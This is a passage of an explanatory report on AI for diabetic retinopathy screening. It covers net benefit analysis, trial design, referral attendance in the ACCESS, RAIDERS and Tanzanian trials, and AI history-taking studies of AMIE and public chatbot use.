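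Making the software nearly perfect brings 36 more people to a specialist, while raising uptake by about 12 percentage points brings 107 more. Even software that missed nobody would bring only 396 people to a specialist, and the original software would match that if uptake rose to 44%.

Because the factors multiply, a 10% relative improvement in any of them raises the total by 10%. Uptake of 40% has much more room to rise than sensitivity of 90%. If any factor is zero, the benefit is zero, so better software will not save anyone's sight where no clinic offers laser treatment or injections.

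The later factors reduce the totals further. Suppose half the people who reach a specialist are treated, and treatment saves the sight of one in ten of them. The three totals in the table then fall to about 18, 20 and 23 people whose sight is saved.

This calculation probably exaggerates the value of higher sensitivity. It assumes that the extra people found are as likely as other patients to need treatment and benefit from it. If their disease is milder, the 36 additional visits will save less sight than 36 typical visits.

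### Net benefit

The product above leaves out false alarms. Net benefit counts them on the same scale as the cases found. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the formula:

net benefit = true positives per person − false positives per person × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here, p is the risk of disease at which a referral becomes worthwhile. If a doctor would refer up to ten people to find one with the disease, p is 10%. The doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary referrals for each case found, so each false positive cancels one-ninth of the benefit of a true positive.

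The value of p depends on how much a referral burdens the patient and the health service, and on how much treatment helps. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking at a heart attack risk above 10% if it cuts that risk by a tenth, or above 5% if it cuts it by a fifth.

The earlier worked example applied IDx-DR's accuracy to 1,000 people, 20% of whom had referable retinopathy. The software correctly flagged about 174 people and wrongly flagged 74. A clinic could instead refer all 1,000, which would find all 200 cases but lead to 800 unnecessary appointments. The next table compares the two policies and gives net benefit per 1,000 people.

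| Risk at which a referral is worthwhile (p) | Unnecessary referrals accepted per case found | Net benefit of using the AI | Net benefit of referring everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 173 | 184 |
| 10% | 9 | 166 | 111 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 | −600 |

A net benefit of 166 is as good as finding 166 people with the disease and raising no false alarms.

Using the AI is better than referring everyone only when p, the lowest risk of disease that justifies a referral, is above about 3.4%. This is the share of people cleared by the AI who have the disease. If a 3% risk is enough to justify a referral, the clinic should also refer the people the AI clears, so there is no reason to run it. If p is above 70%, the AI's flags are wrong too often to justify a referral, and the clinic would do better to refer nobody.

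At a prevalence of 5%, the same software is worth using when p is between about 0.7% and 33%. So equally accurate software can be worth using in one service and not in another. A city with plenty of eye clinics might set p at 2% and refer anyone above that risk. It should use the software if prevalence is 5%, but refer everyone if prevalence is 20%. A region where patients travel for a day to see the only specialist might set p at 40%, which would make the software worth using at a prevalence of 20% but not at 5%.

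England already has human graders, so the relevant comparison there is between the software's net benefit and theirs.

Net benefit still depends on a judgement about p, which depends on the later steps in care. If few patients attend their appointments, or if treatment does little for mild disease, finding a case is worth less and p should be higher. The formula also gives a mild case the same weight as one that is about to cause blindness.

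### Other ways in which tests affect health

Tests can also help or harm patients in ways that have little to do with accuracy. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) presents a framework built from published trials that randomised patients to different tests and followed them through treatment. It divides care into five steps: staff carry out the test, a clinician considers the result, the clinician combines it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, the clinician chooses a treatment, and the patient receives it. A new test can affect patients' health by changing any of these steps. The table gives examples from the trials, with possible equivalents in eye screening.

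| What the new test changes | Example from a trial | Possible equivalent in eye screening |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure | Removing fewer lymph nodes to check whether breast cancer has spread causes less swelling of the arm | A camera that works without drops spares patients blurred vision |
| How often it gives a usable result | Exercise heart tracings were inconclusive more often than stress ultrasound, so more patients went on to an invasive test | Unreadable photographs lead to extra appointments |
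| Accuracy | A fluorescence technique helped doctors find and treat more early bladder tumours, and fewer came back | Software finds disease that a grader missed |
| Doctors' confidence | Surgeons wanted to confirm scans showing incurable lung cancer, so just as many patients had their chests opened | A specialist who distrusts the software repeats the examination |
| Speed | Ventilated patients with pneumonia got laboratory results 2.8 days sooner and spent fewer days on the ventilator | Patients get a result before they go home |
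| Patients' beliefs and behaviour | People with back pain who had an X-ray later reported more pain than people who did not | A clear result leads somebody to skip the next check |

These examples limit the argument of Lord, Irwig and Simes. Two tests that find the same cases may still lead to different outcomes, because one is quicker or patients react to it differently. Accuracy studies are therefore enough only if such differences are likely to be small, or clearly favour the new test.

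A faster result also helps only if someone acts on it. In another trial, doctors received rapid test results for chest infections but waited for the slower bacterial results before deciding on treatment.

The lung cancer trial shows why researchers should record the intermediate steps as well as the final outcome. The scans identified patients whom surgery could not cure. Because the researchers had recorded treatment decisions, they could trace the lack of benefit to surgeons' strong preference for operating, when they might otherwise have blamed the scanner.

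### For and against requiring trials

Rodger and colleagues argue that tests should have to meet the same standard as drugs. A randomised trial measures the combined effect of everything in the table, along with any effects the researchers did not expect. It can count patients whose test failed, whom accuracy studies often leave out. Because it compares tests by what happens to patients, it does not need a reference standard and can show that a new test is better than the best existing one.

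Changes in doctors' decisions may be a poor substitute for patient outcomes. *Systematic review of the effects of care*, a review of rules that help doctors reach a diagnosis, cites an analysis of a large sample of diagnostic trials. In those trials, a test's effect on further investigation and treatment did not correlate with its effect on patients. This may be partly because many of the trials were too small to measure outcomes precisely, which would hide a real correlation.

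Trials of diagnostic tests are often poorly done, which is one reason not to demand a trial for every test. Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017), in *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias*, examined 103 such trials published between 2004 and 2007 and judged 101 of them to be at risk of bias. Only five kept patients from knowing which test had guided their care. A quarter left more than 10% of their patients out of the main analysis. The typical trial had 166 people in each group, compared with 425 in a sample of treatment trials from about the same time.

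Some of the 101 trials may have been better run than their published reports suggest, and the 2017 review did not include screening trials. But some bias is hard to avoid, because a doctor usually has to know a test result to act on it, whereas a drug trial can use identical-looking pills. Where researchers cannot control these biases, the review suggests that smaller observational studies and modelling may give more reliable answers.

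Trials of tests also need to be large, because most patients would get the same care whichever test they had. Suppose a new test changes the care of 10 in every 100 patients and improves those 10 patients' chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points. The average improvement across all 100 is only one percentage point. Detecting an improvement ten times smaller takes roughly 100 times as many patients, so the trial needs to be about 100 times as large as one limited to patients whose care would change. Trials that measure rare outcomes, such as sight loss, need even more patients.

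*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (2025) discusses a design that reduces the dilution. Every patient has both tests, and the researchers randomise only those whose results disagree. This could suit eye screening, because software and a human can read the same photograph. Rodger and colleagues warn that doctors would know the results conflicted, which could influence treatment and make recruitment harder. The design also cannot show the benefit of a faster result, because every patient has had both readings before the trial begins.

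Cost and time are further objections to trials. Macdonald and colleagues accept that measuring sight loss often requires impractically large and long studies. They suggest testing the software in stages, first on stored photographs, then alongside human graders without acting on its results. If it does well, researchers let it affect care. Second graders could then check more than the usual 10% of photographs that the software marks as clear. Researchers could also introduce the software at different sites in a random order, so that a successful trial leads directly to a national roll-out.

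People in England already have a good screening programme while they wait for the results of a trial. Waiting does more harm in places without screening, because some people with treatable disease will lose their sight in the meantime. That strengthens the case for starting early there, ideally with a rollout in random order so that researchers can still learn whether screening works.

Software may also change before a trial ends. The UK committee's 2021 review found evidence that version 2.1 of EyeArt was safe and cost-effective, but by the 2026 review, the main evidence from England concerned version 3.0.0. A trial that followed patients for five years could produce results for a product no longer in use.

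The reasoning of Lord, Irwig and Simes suggests that a trial's result should still apply to an updated system if a comparison on stored photographs shows that the new version finds disease in the same people as the version in the trial, with no more false alarms. If the new version finds much more disease, researchers need evidence that treatment helps the extra patients.

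## What happens to people after AI flags their retinal photograph?

A flag protects sight only if the person learns about it, sees a specialist and gets any treatment they need. In randomised trials in Rwanda and Tanzania, more people saw a specialist when they got the software's result on the spot. In a US trial, AI led to many more eye exams, but about the same share of patients saw a specialist with and without it. In the AI groups of the three trials, between about a third and two thirds of the people who should have seen a specialist did not, and none of the trials measured eyesight.

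### Where patients drop out without AI

Researchers call the route from screening to long-term treatment a care cascade, because fewer people remain at each step. A 2026 review in BMJ Open covered 46 US studies of this cascade in adults with diabetes. ReachMD's *US Diabetic Retinopathy Care Cascade Shows Major Drop-Offs* (2026) gives the review's main figures.

| Step | Range across studies | Median |
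|---|---|---|
| Adults with diabetes who have their eyes screened every two years | 15.5–78.7% | 59.4% |
| People with retinopathy who do not know they have it | 54.9–88.5% | 70.1% |
| People diagnosed in primary care who then reach eye care | 30.9–62.7% | 52.0% |
| People who later lapse from follow-up | 55.3–77.8% | 70.3% |

If these medians applied to 100 people with retinopathy, about 59 would be screened, 31 would reach eye care and 9 would stay in it. The true numbers could be much higher or lower, because the medians come from different groups of people and the studies defined the steps differently. The reviewers did not combine them for these reasons. The second row also overlaps with the first, since people who have never had their eyes checked are unlikely to know they have early disease.

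The reviewers linked these losses to younger age, systemic racism, language barriers, poor transport and lack of insurance. Drop-out also occurs outside the United States. In New Zealand, 433 of the 1,909 people (23%) whom the screening service referred with retinopathy dropped out of care completely.

Software in a primary care clinic could help with the first three steps. Staff can photograph patients who came for something else, tell them the result before they leave, and book the specialist appointment. It can help much less with the last step, because patients who need repeated treatment still have to return to an eye clinic each time.

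Even when programmes offer the eye exam during another appointment, many people do not go on to see a specialist. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* cites follow-up rates of 30% to 75% in such programmes.

### An eye exam during a diabetes appointment

The ACCESS trial tested whether software could spare young people a separate trip for their eye exam. Researchers enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. None had known diabetic eye disease or an eye exam in the past six months. The researchers randomly assigned 81 of them to have their eyes photographed at that visit and the images read by the software, IDx-DR. The other 83 got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered, and a handout on how to arrange one.

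Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of the 83 in the other group (22%). The trial's design made a completion rate near 100% likely in the AI group, because the exam took five to ten minutes and the patients were already in the building. The software could also read every photograph, which is less likely in older adults. The trial shows how many young people miss an eye exam when it requires a second appointment, even after staff have explained why they need it.

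IDx-DR flagged 25 of the 81. Staff told them straight away and explained why they should see a specialist, and 16 of the 25 (64%) did so within six months. The researchers compared this with the 22% in the other group, but the 25 had just heard that they had signs of eye disease, while the 83 people in the other group had heard only that people with diabetes should have their eyes checked.

About the same share of each whole group saw an eye specialist, 16 of 81 patients with AI and 18 of 83 without it, but the software changed which patients went. All 16 in the AI group had been flagged, while none of the 18 in the comparison group turned out to have diabetic eye disease.

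Many of those flags were false alarms, however. A retina specialist checked the photographs and found that the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. Those rates imply that about ten of the 81 people had the disease and about 15 of the 25 flags were wrong, so some of the 16 specialist visits were probably unnecessary. But if the disease was equally common in the comparison group, about ten people there also had it and were still undiagnosed six months later.

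The regulator had authorised IDx-DR only for adults. Some participants already knew the system from an earlier study, which may have made them more willing to accept it. One of the researchers was a director of the company that sells the system, though he had no access to the underlying data.

### Getting the result on the spot

ACCESS could not separate the effect of a fast result from the effect of combining two appointments. The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda came closer to isolating the effect of speed. In 2021, software called Cybersight AI read the photographs of 823 people with diabetes at four health facilities and flagged 275 of them. The researchers randomly assigned 136 of those flagged to get their result immediately, with a report colour-coded by severity. The other 139 got theirs by text message and phone three to five days later, after a human grader had read their photographs.

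In the immediate group, 70 people (51.5%) attended the referral appointment, compared with 55 (39.6%) in the delayed group. Everyone had 30 days to attend after learning their result, so the delayed group had just as long as the immediate group.

The software had flagged everyone in both groups, so better detection cannot explain the difference in attendance. But the groups differed in how they got their results as well as how soon. One group was told at the clinic and received a printed or on-screen report, while the other was told remotely. The odds of attending were 1.62 times as high in the immediate group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 2.61, so the true effect could be close to nothing or considerably larger than the estimate.

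A bigger trial in Tanzania, which enrolled 2,378 people attending diabetic eye screening at 24 hospitals, found a larger difference. LSHTM announced the results in October 2026. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, 35.9% of people with referable retinopathy in the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the standard screening group. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days with AI and 36.9 days without it.

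The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023), describes how the two groups were to get their results. In the AI group, software called SELENA+ read the photographs while the patient was still there. A member of the screening team then explained in person what retinopathy is, how it can damage sight and that effective treatment exists. In the standard group, staff took the photographs back to the eye hospital on a laptop, where a trainee ophthalmologist graded them two to four weeks later. Patients with referable disease then got the same advice by phone.

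The trial's main outcome was attendance within eight weeks of screening, so people in the standard group had only about four to six weeks left once they knew they needed to go. Some may have attended later, which would narrow the twofold gap between the groups. A few weeks' delay matters little for most people with moderate retinopathy, but it can matter for someone whose retina is already bleeding.

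The percentages depend on accuracy as well as attendance, because the researchers counted everyone whom certified graders in the UK judged to have referable disease, including people the screening had missed. Suppose, using invented rates, that the software found 90% of these people and the trainee ophthalmologists found 70%. Attendance among those of them told to go would then be about 40% with AI and 26% without it, so part of the gain could come from finding more disease.

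Before the trial, 42% of people referred by the same screening programme attended, according to ISRCTN. That is higher than in either trial group, but it excludes people whose disease was missed.

Even in the better group, 64.1% of people with referable retinopathy did not reach the clinic within eight weeks. A fast result and a conversation with a health worker do not cover travel costs or a day's lost wages. Everyone in the trial had already come to a screening session, so the trial provides no evidence about people who never attend one.

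### Six studies combined

Before the Tanzanian results came out, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies of attendance. On average, people in the AI groups were 1.89 times as likely to attend as people in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The average difference was 24 percentage points.

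| Study | Comparison | Attended with AI | Attended in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, US (randomised) | Everyone referred for an eye exam | 64.0% | 21.7% |
| US primary care clinic | Everyone referred, using earlier records | 55.4% | 18.7% |
| US telemedicine programme | Remote human reading in the previous 18 months | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| China | Human reading in the previous six weeks | 77.8% | 58.4% |
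| RAIDERS, Rwanda (randomised) | Result after three to five days | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Thailand | Reading by staff in alternate weeks | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% |

The results favoured AI in all six studies, but by very different amounts. Leigh and colleagues estimate that 92% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of 1.89 is therefore a poor prediction of the result at any particular clinic.

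The first two rows have the same problem as ACCESS because they compare people with a positive result to everyone with diabetes. In the other four, the comparison group also had their photographs read. People were about 1.2 to 1.3 times as likely to attend with AI in three of these, and about three times as likely in the fourth, the US telemedicine programme. That study counted only appointments at one university eye institute and compared patients from different periods, so other changes could have contributed to the difference.

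Leigh and colleagues judged both randomised trials to be at low risk of bias, but three of the other four studies to be at serious risk. The time allowed for attending also varied, from two weeks in China to a year in the US primary care clinic. In that clinic, attendance was 32.6% after three months and 55.4% after twelve, so the deadline can change a result considerably.

The average difference is one extra completed referral for about every four patients referred, not every four screened as the review says, because the percentages exclude people with a negative result. In clinics like those in Rwanda, where the software flagged a third of patients, staff would have to screen about 12 people to gain one extra completed referral.

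#### The two figures for Thailand

Leigh and colleagues give attendance in the Thai study's comparison group as 70.9% in their table and 77.3% in their text. *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2025) provides counts that account for both figures.

Staff who read photographs without AI identified 175 patients for possible referral. They sent 11 to the referral centre at once, and eight went. They booked the other 164 to see a visiting ophthalmologist, and 116 attended. In total, 124 of the 175 patients (70.9%) attended these first appointments. The ophthalmologist then referred 11 of the 116 for eye problems other than retinopathy, and nine went. Across the two groups of 11 referred patients, 17 of 22 (77.3%) went.

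Neither figure is a good match for the 89.1% in the AI group. The software flagged 201 people, and a specialist who reviewed the photographs agreed about 129 of them. The 89.1% is the share of those 129 who attended, so it leaves out the 72 people whose flags the specialist rejected. The 70.9% comes mostly from people seeing a visiting doctor, and half of the patients behind the 77.3% were referred for something other than retinopathy.

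The closest comparison is with the 11 people whom staff referred at once, 72.7% of whom attended. Ruamviboonsuk, Thongthong and colleagues (2023) use that figure in *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking*, a report on the project for its Thai funder. But with only 11 people, one visit more or fewer would change the figure by nine percentage points. The Thai study is weak evidence that AI improves attendance, whichever figure is used in the average.

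### Would a fast human reading do the same?

Leigh and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher attendance. When the result is immediate, staff can explain it, answer questions and book the next appointment while the patient is still there. Reading photographs in the clinic also lets a service refer only people who have a reason to go, instead of everyone with diabetes. Several of the studies also gave patients other support. The US primary care clinic phoned patients to schedule their visits, the Thai platform sent text reminders, and patients in China received written advice generated with the help of a language model.

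A clinic can send reminders and refer patients selectively without AI, even if its results arrive slowly. *Effectiveness of Teleretinal Imaging–Based Hospital Referral Compared With Universal Referral* describes a trial that randomly assigned eight clinics either to refer every patient to hospital or to take photographs first. In the clinics that took photographs, 76% of patients had no signs of retinopathy. Only the remaining quarter, who had signs of disease or unreadable photographs, needed to go to hospital.

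An immediate result does not require AI either. Leigh and colleagues point out that a grader could work in the clinic, or read photographs over a live connection while the patient waits. If a fast result and the conversation that follows persuade people to attend, a human reading should work about as well. The RAIDERS result supports this, because the software had found the disease in both groups and attendance still differed.

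Finding the graders would be difficult in practice. Twenty-four Tanzanian hospitals would each need a trained person on hand to read retinal photographs whenever a patient came in, and the shortage of such people in the region was a reason for trying AI. One grader could cover several sites over a live connection, but would have to be free when patients came in. Software can read photographs at every site at once, though it still needs a working camera and sometimes an internet connection, as the earlier Thai clinics found.

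The comparison groups in these trials received the existing service, which was often slow for reasons unrelated to who read the photographs. In Tanzania, the images travelled to the hospital on a laptop, and uploading them the same day might have shortened the wait of two to four weeks. The trial is therefore good evidence that this programme did better with AI than with its old routine, but it cannot show how AI would compare with a faster human service that cost the same.

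Leigh and colleagues recommend factorial trials, which test several changes at once in different combinations. Researchers could assign patients to software or human reading, then give half of each group their results immediately and the other half after a delay. Comparing the four groups would show how much of the gain comes from speed and whether it matters if software or a person reads the photograph. A further split could test counselling or reminders.

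If a clinic's graders can already give patients their results the same day, AI will probably do little to increase attendance at follow-up appointments. A clinic whose patients wait weeks for results could gain a lot, particularly if staff also use the time with the patient to explain the result and book the appointment.

### From attendance to eyesight

Attendance is only a surrogate outcome, because a visit does not save sight if the flag was a false alarm, the disease is too mild to treat, or the patient never completes the treatment. Three of the six studies in the review by Leigh and colleagues also counted unreadable photographs as a reason for referral, so some of the people who attended may have had healthy eyes.

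According to the ISRCTN registry, the Tanzanian researchers planned to count how many patients in each group started treatment for retinopathy. That would be a better guide than attendance because it excludes visits that led to no treatment. Their registered outcomes also include a modelled estimate of cost and quality of life, but no measurement of eyesight.

A University of Wisconsin trial that began in February 2026 aims to include 1,700 people at four primary care clinics, according to the listing on Syfrah (2026). It randomly assigns whole clinics to AI screening or usual care, and measures how many patients get an eye exam and how many complete follow-up within five months. With only four clinics, a difference in how well they are run could easily look like an effect of the software.

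In place of such measurements, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* uses a model called CAREVL to compare AI screening in the clinic with the usual examination by an eye care provider. The model predicts that after five years, 1,535 of every 100,000 people with diabetes would have lost vision with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with the usual examination, a reduction of 90 people, or about 6%.

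CAREVL is a Markov model. It follows simulated patients through a set of states, such as having no retinopathy, having it and losing vision. At each time step, every patient has a certain probability of moving to another state. The researchers supply those probabilities, including how likely people are to be screened, see a specialist and get treatment. No real patient's sight was tested, so the prediction is only as reliable as those inputs.

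Attendance after a flag, for example, was 64% within six months in Baltimore, while only 36% of Tanzanians with referable disease attended within eight weeks. A model that used the first figure would predict more sight saved than one that used the second. The predicted benefit also does not require the software to be more accurate than an eye doctor, because at equal accuracy AI exams will find more disease if more people complete them than visit an eye doctor. The result therefore does not apply to a country such as England, where most people with diabetes already have their retinas photographed.

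Two of CAREVL's four authors also have interests in the result. Michael Abràmoff is an investor in and director of Digital Diagnostics, which sells IDx-DR and publishes the study's summary on its website. Roomsa Channa, the lead author, is running the Wisconsin trial. Although these interests do not make the estimate wrong, they are a reason for independent researchers to test its assumptions.

The predicted effect is small, which helps explain why nobody has measured it. A trial would need about 300,000 people in each group, all followed for five years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1,625 and 1,535 cases per 100,000.

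A trial limited to people who already have serious retinopathy could be much smaller. Suppose 20% of them would lose sight within five years without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. If AI raised the share treated from 18% to 36%, sight loss would fall from 18.2% to 16.4%. Detecting that difference would take about 7,000 people in each group. That is still several times the size of the whole Tanzanian trial, and most participants in that trial would not have had such serious disease.

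## Can AI take the history that an image does not contain?

A retinal photograph cannot show when a patient's sight changed, which medicines they take, whether they are pregnant or what they fear. Clinicians learn these things by taking a history, which means asking about the current problem, past illnesses, treatment and daily life. AI can now hold this kind of interview. In a supervised study at a Boston clinic, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for nine in ten patients. But in a randomised study in the UK, people who consulted chatbots about a medical problem did no better than those who looked for answers in their usual way. Later evidence suggests that AI does better when it leads the interview.

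### What a history adds to a photograph

A patient's history changes what a test result means. Someone with twenty years of poorly controlled diabetes is more likely to have retinopathy than someone diagnosed last year, so a flag from the software is more likely to be right (its positive predictive value is higher). Suppose that, based on their histories, the first person has a 40% chance of referable retinopathy and the second a 2% chance. With the accuracy IDx-DR achieved in US clinics, a flag would raise those chances to 86% and 16%.

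Clinicians also use the history to choose which test to do. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Bayesian Decision-Making Algorithm* describes 79 patients referred with sudden loss of vision. Thirteen had bleeding inside the eye, but six had migraine, three had inflamed arteries in the head and two had disease in the visual pathways of the brain. A retinal photograph is the wrong test for several of these conditions. Only 24 of the 79 referrals included the correct diagnosis, and 37 included no diagnosis or only a symptom.

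Even when the photograph is the right test, the patient's history can change what should happen next. Suppose software finds moderate retinopathy, with no sign of damage at the macula, in each of five people with diabetes.

| What the person reports | Why it matters | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms, and the same finding last year | The disease appears stable | A routine specialist or surveillance appointment |
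| New floating specks and a shadow at the edge of vision since this morning | The retina may be bleeding or coming loose outside the area photographed | A full eye examination the same day |
| She is ten weeks pregnant | Pregnancy can speed up retinopathy, and some blood pressure drugs can harm the fetus | Eye checks every few months and a prompt review of her medicines |
| A new drug has brought his blood sugar down sharply | A rapid fall can make retinopathy worse for a time, although good control protects sight in the long run | An earlier repeat check, usually while continuing the drug |
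| Her father went blind after laser treatment, and she does not plan to attend | She may think that the laser caused his blindness | A conversation about what treatment does, before booking |

A form with three fixed questions could identify the second, third and fourth people. The fifth person's fear would probably emerge only if somebody asked an open question and followed up on the answer.

### How often the history gives the diagnosis

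Medical teachers often say that doctors can make 80% of diagnoses from the history alone. In *A History of Patient History-Taking*, Zander (2022) traced the saying to a series of small studies. In most of them, doctors wrote down a diagnosis after talking to each patient, then compared it with their final diagnosis after examinations and tests.

| Study | Patients | Final diagnosis reached from the history |
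|---|---|---|
| Robert Platt's own patients, 1947 | 100 | 74% |
| General medical clinic, UK, 1975 | 80 | 82.5% |
| Medical clinic, 1980 | 630 | 56% |
| Salt Lake City, 1992 | 80 | 76% |
| India, 2000 | 98 | 79% |
| Neuro-ophthalmology clinic, Los Angeles, 2009 | 115 | 88% |

Zander's average of 75.9% gives each study equal weight. If each patient counts equally instead, the figure is about 66%, because the largest study had the lowest result.

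In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (1975), Hampton, Harrison and colleagues found that the history was enough to diagnose 66 of 80 patients, while the physical examination and laboratory tests helped with seven each. But the doctors had read a referral letter before they met the patient, and for 33 patients the family doctor had already made the diagnosis that the clinic eventually accepted. The history was also less useful for predicting how patients would be managed, which doctors did correctly in 60 cases.

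Other findings suggest that the share depends on the complaint. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 243 patients with chest symptoms, only 41% of whom had a correct diagnosis after the history. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) covered 119 primary care visits. Doctors thought of the correct diagnosis from the patient's opening complaint in 78% of cases and from the rest of the history in another 16%. Examinations and quick tests mainly helped them rule out alternatives, so a doctor who stopped after the history would have had more possibilities left to consider.

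These studies also favour the history because doctors take it first, so it is credited with every easy case. The doctors or clinics that made the first diagnosis often made the final one too, so a confident first impression could have influenced it. Hampton and colleagues warned against applying their result beyond non-urgent outpatients with specific complaints. The result does not apply to retinopathy screening, where most people have no symptoms to describe and only an examination or a photograph can find the disease.

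### AMIE at a Boston clinic

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can converse and give advice. An LLM can make good use of a history that someone else has written down. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* gave ChatGPT the histories from 30 written cases, and ChatGPT named the correct diagnosis in 76.6% of cases, close to the doctors' results in the older studies. When the examination and test results were added, this rose to 93.3%. But the writer of each case had already chosen which facts to include.

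AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system designed to collect those facts itself. In studies including Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues' *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), it interviewed actors playing patients and did at least as well as primary care doctors, though the doctors had to type their questions, which they don't normally do. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* describes a later comparison with 21 primary care doctors on 100 simulated cases, each lasting several visits. AMIE chose treatments and tests about as well as the doctors did, and sometimes better.

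*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred adults typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE kept a running summary of the patient, a working list of diagnoses and a list of missing facts, which it used to choose its next question. It then showed the patient its summary to correct and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the conversation and a summary before the appointment.

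A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger, was very distressed or asked to end it, or if AMIE's advice might cause harm. Nobody had to stop a conversation, but the supervisor spoke to the patient on three occasions: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

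Ninety-eight of the patients went on to see a doctor. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included that one or something very close to it for 88 patients (90%). It was in the top three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%).

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) attribute this advantage to the doctors' ability to examine the patient,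 read the medical record and draw on experience of their own clinic, while AMIE had only the typed conversation.

The interviews also revealed problems that the clinic's booking records had missed. Two people had to leave the study mid-conversation because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem, both of which the study excluded. The records listed other reasons for both appointments.

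### What 100 supervised conversations can show

The Boston study shows that patients can complete this kind of interview before an appointment and that doctors can use the result. Of 114 people who started, 100 finished. In 75% of the 44 survey responses from doctors who had been able to read the material, the doctor described it as helpful for preparing.

The absence of stops in 100 conversations is weaker evidence of safety. If supervisors needed to stop 3% of conversations in the long run, 100 in a row would still pass without a stop about one time in 20, so the result cannot exclude a rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, supervisors would have stopped about 43 conversations if all 1,452 of the clinic's urgent appointments during the study had included one.

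The participants were also at lower risk than a clinic's usual patients. Staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but the participants tended to be younger. No participant needed to go to an emergency department, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise someone who did. It also did not test AMIE without a physician watching.

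Every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether the interviews led to better diagnoses, shorter appointments or healthier patients. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, who both work for Google, acknowledge that the study does not support any numerical claim about benefit.

One weakness of the 90% figure is that no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Their diagnosis was often the doctor's best judgement about an illness that got better by itself, and many of those doctors had already seen AMIE's suggestions, which could have influenced them. But AMIE's accuracy was also high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, so this influence is unlikely to explain most of the result.

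### When the public consult a chatbot

AMIE was built to interview patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people have to manage the conversation with an LLM themselves. The study gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written medical scenarios each and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

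Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the best action |
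|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Controls | A little under half | About 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a chatbot, so the chatbots seem to have made people worse at this part of the task. They made no clear difference to people's choice of action. Choosing an action at random would have been right 20% of the time.

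Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but they mentioned one in only 66 to 73% of conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts. In seven of these, the participant supplied more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

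The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants included one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 39% were correct, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant said they made their choice because the AI had seemed confident.

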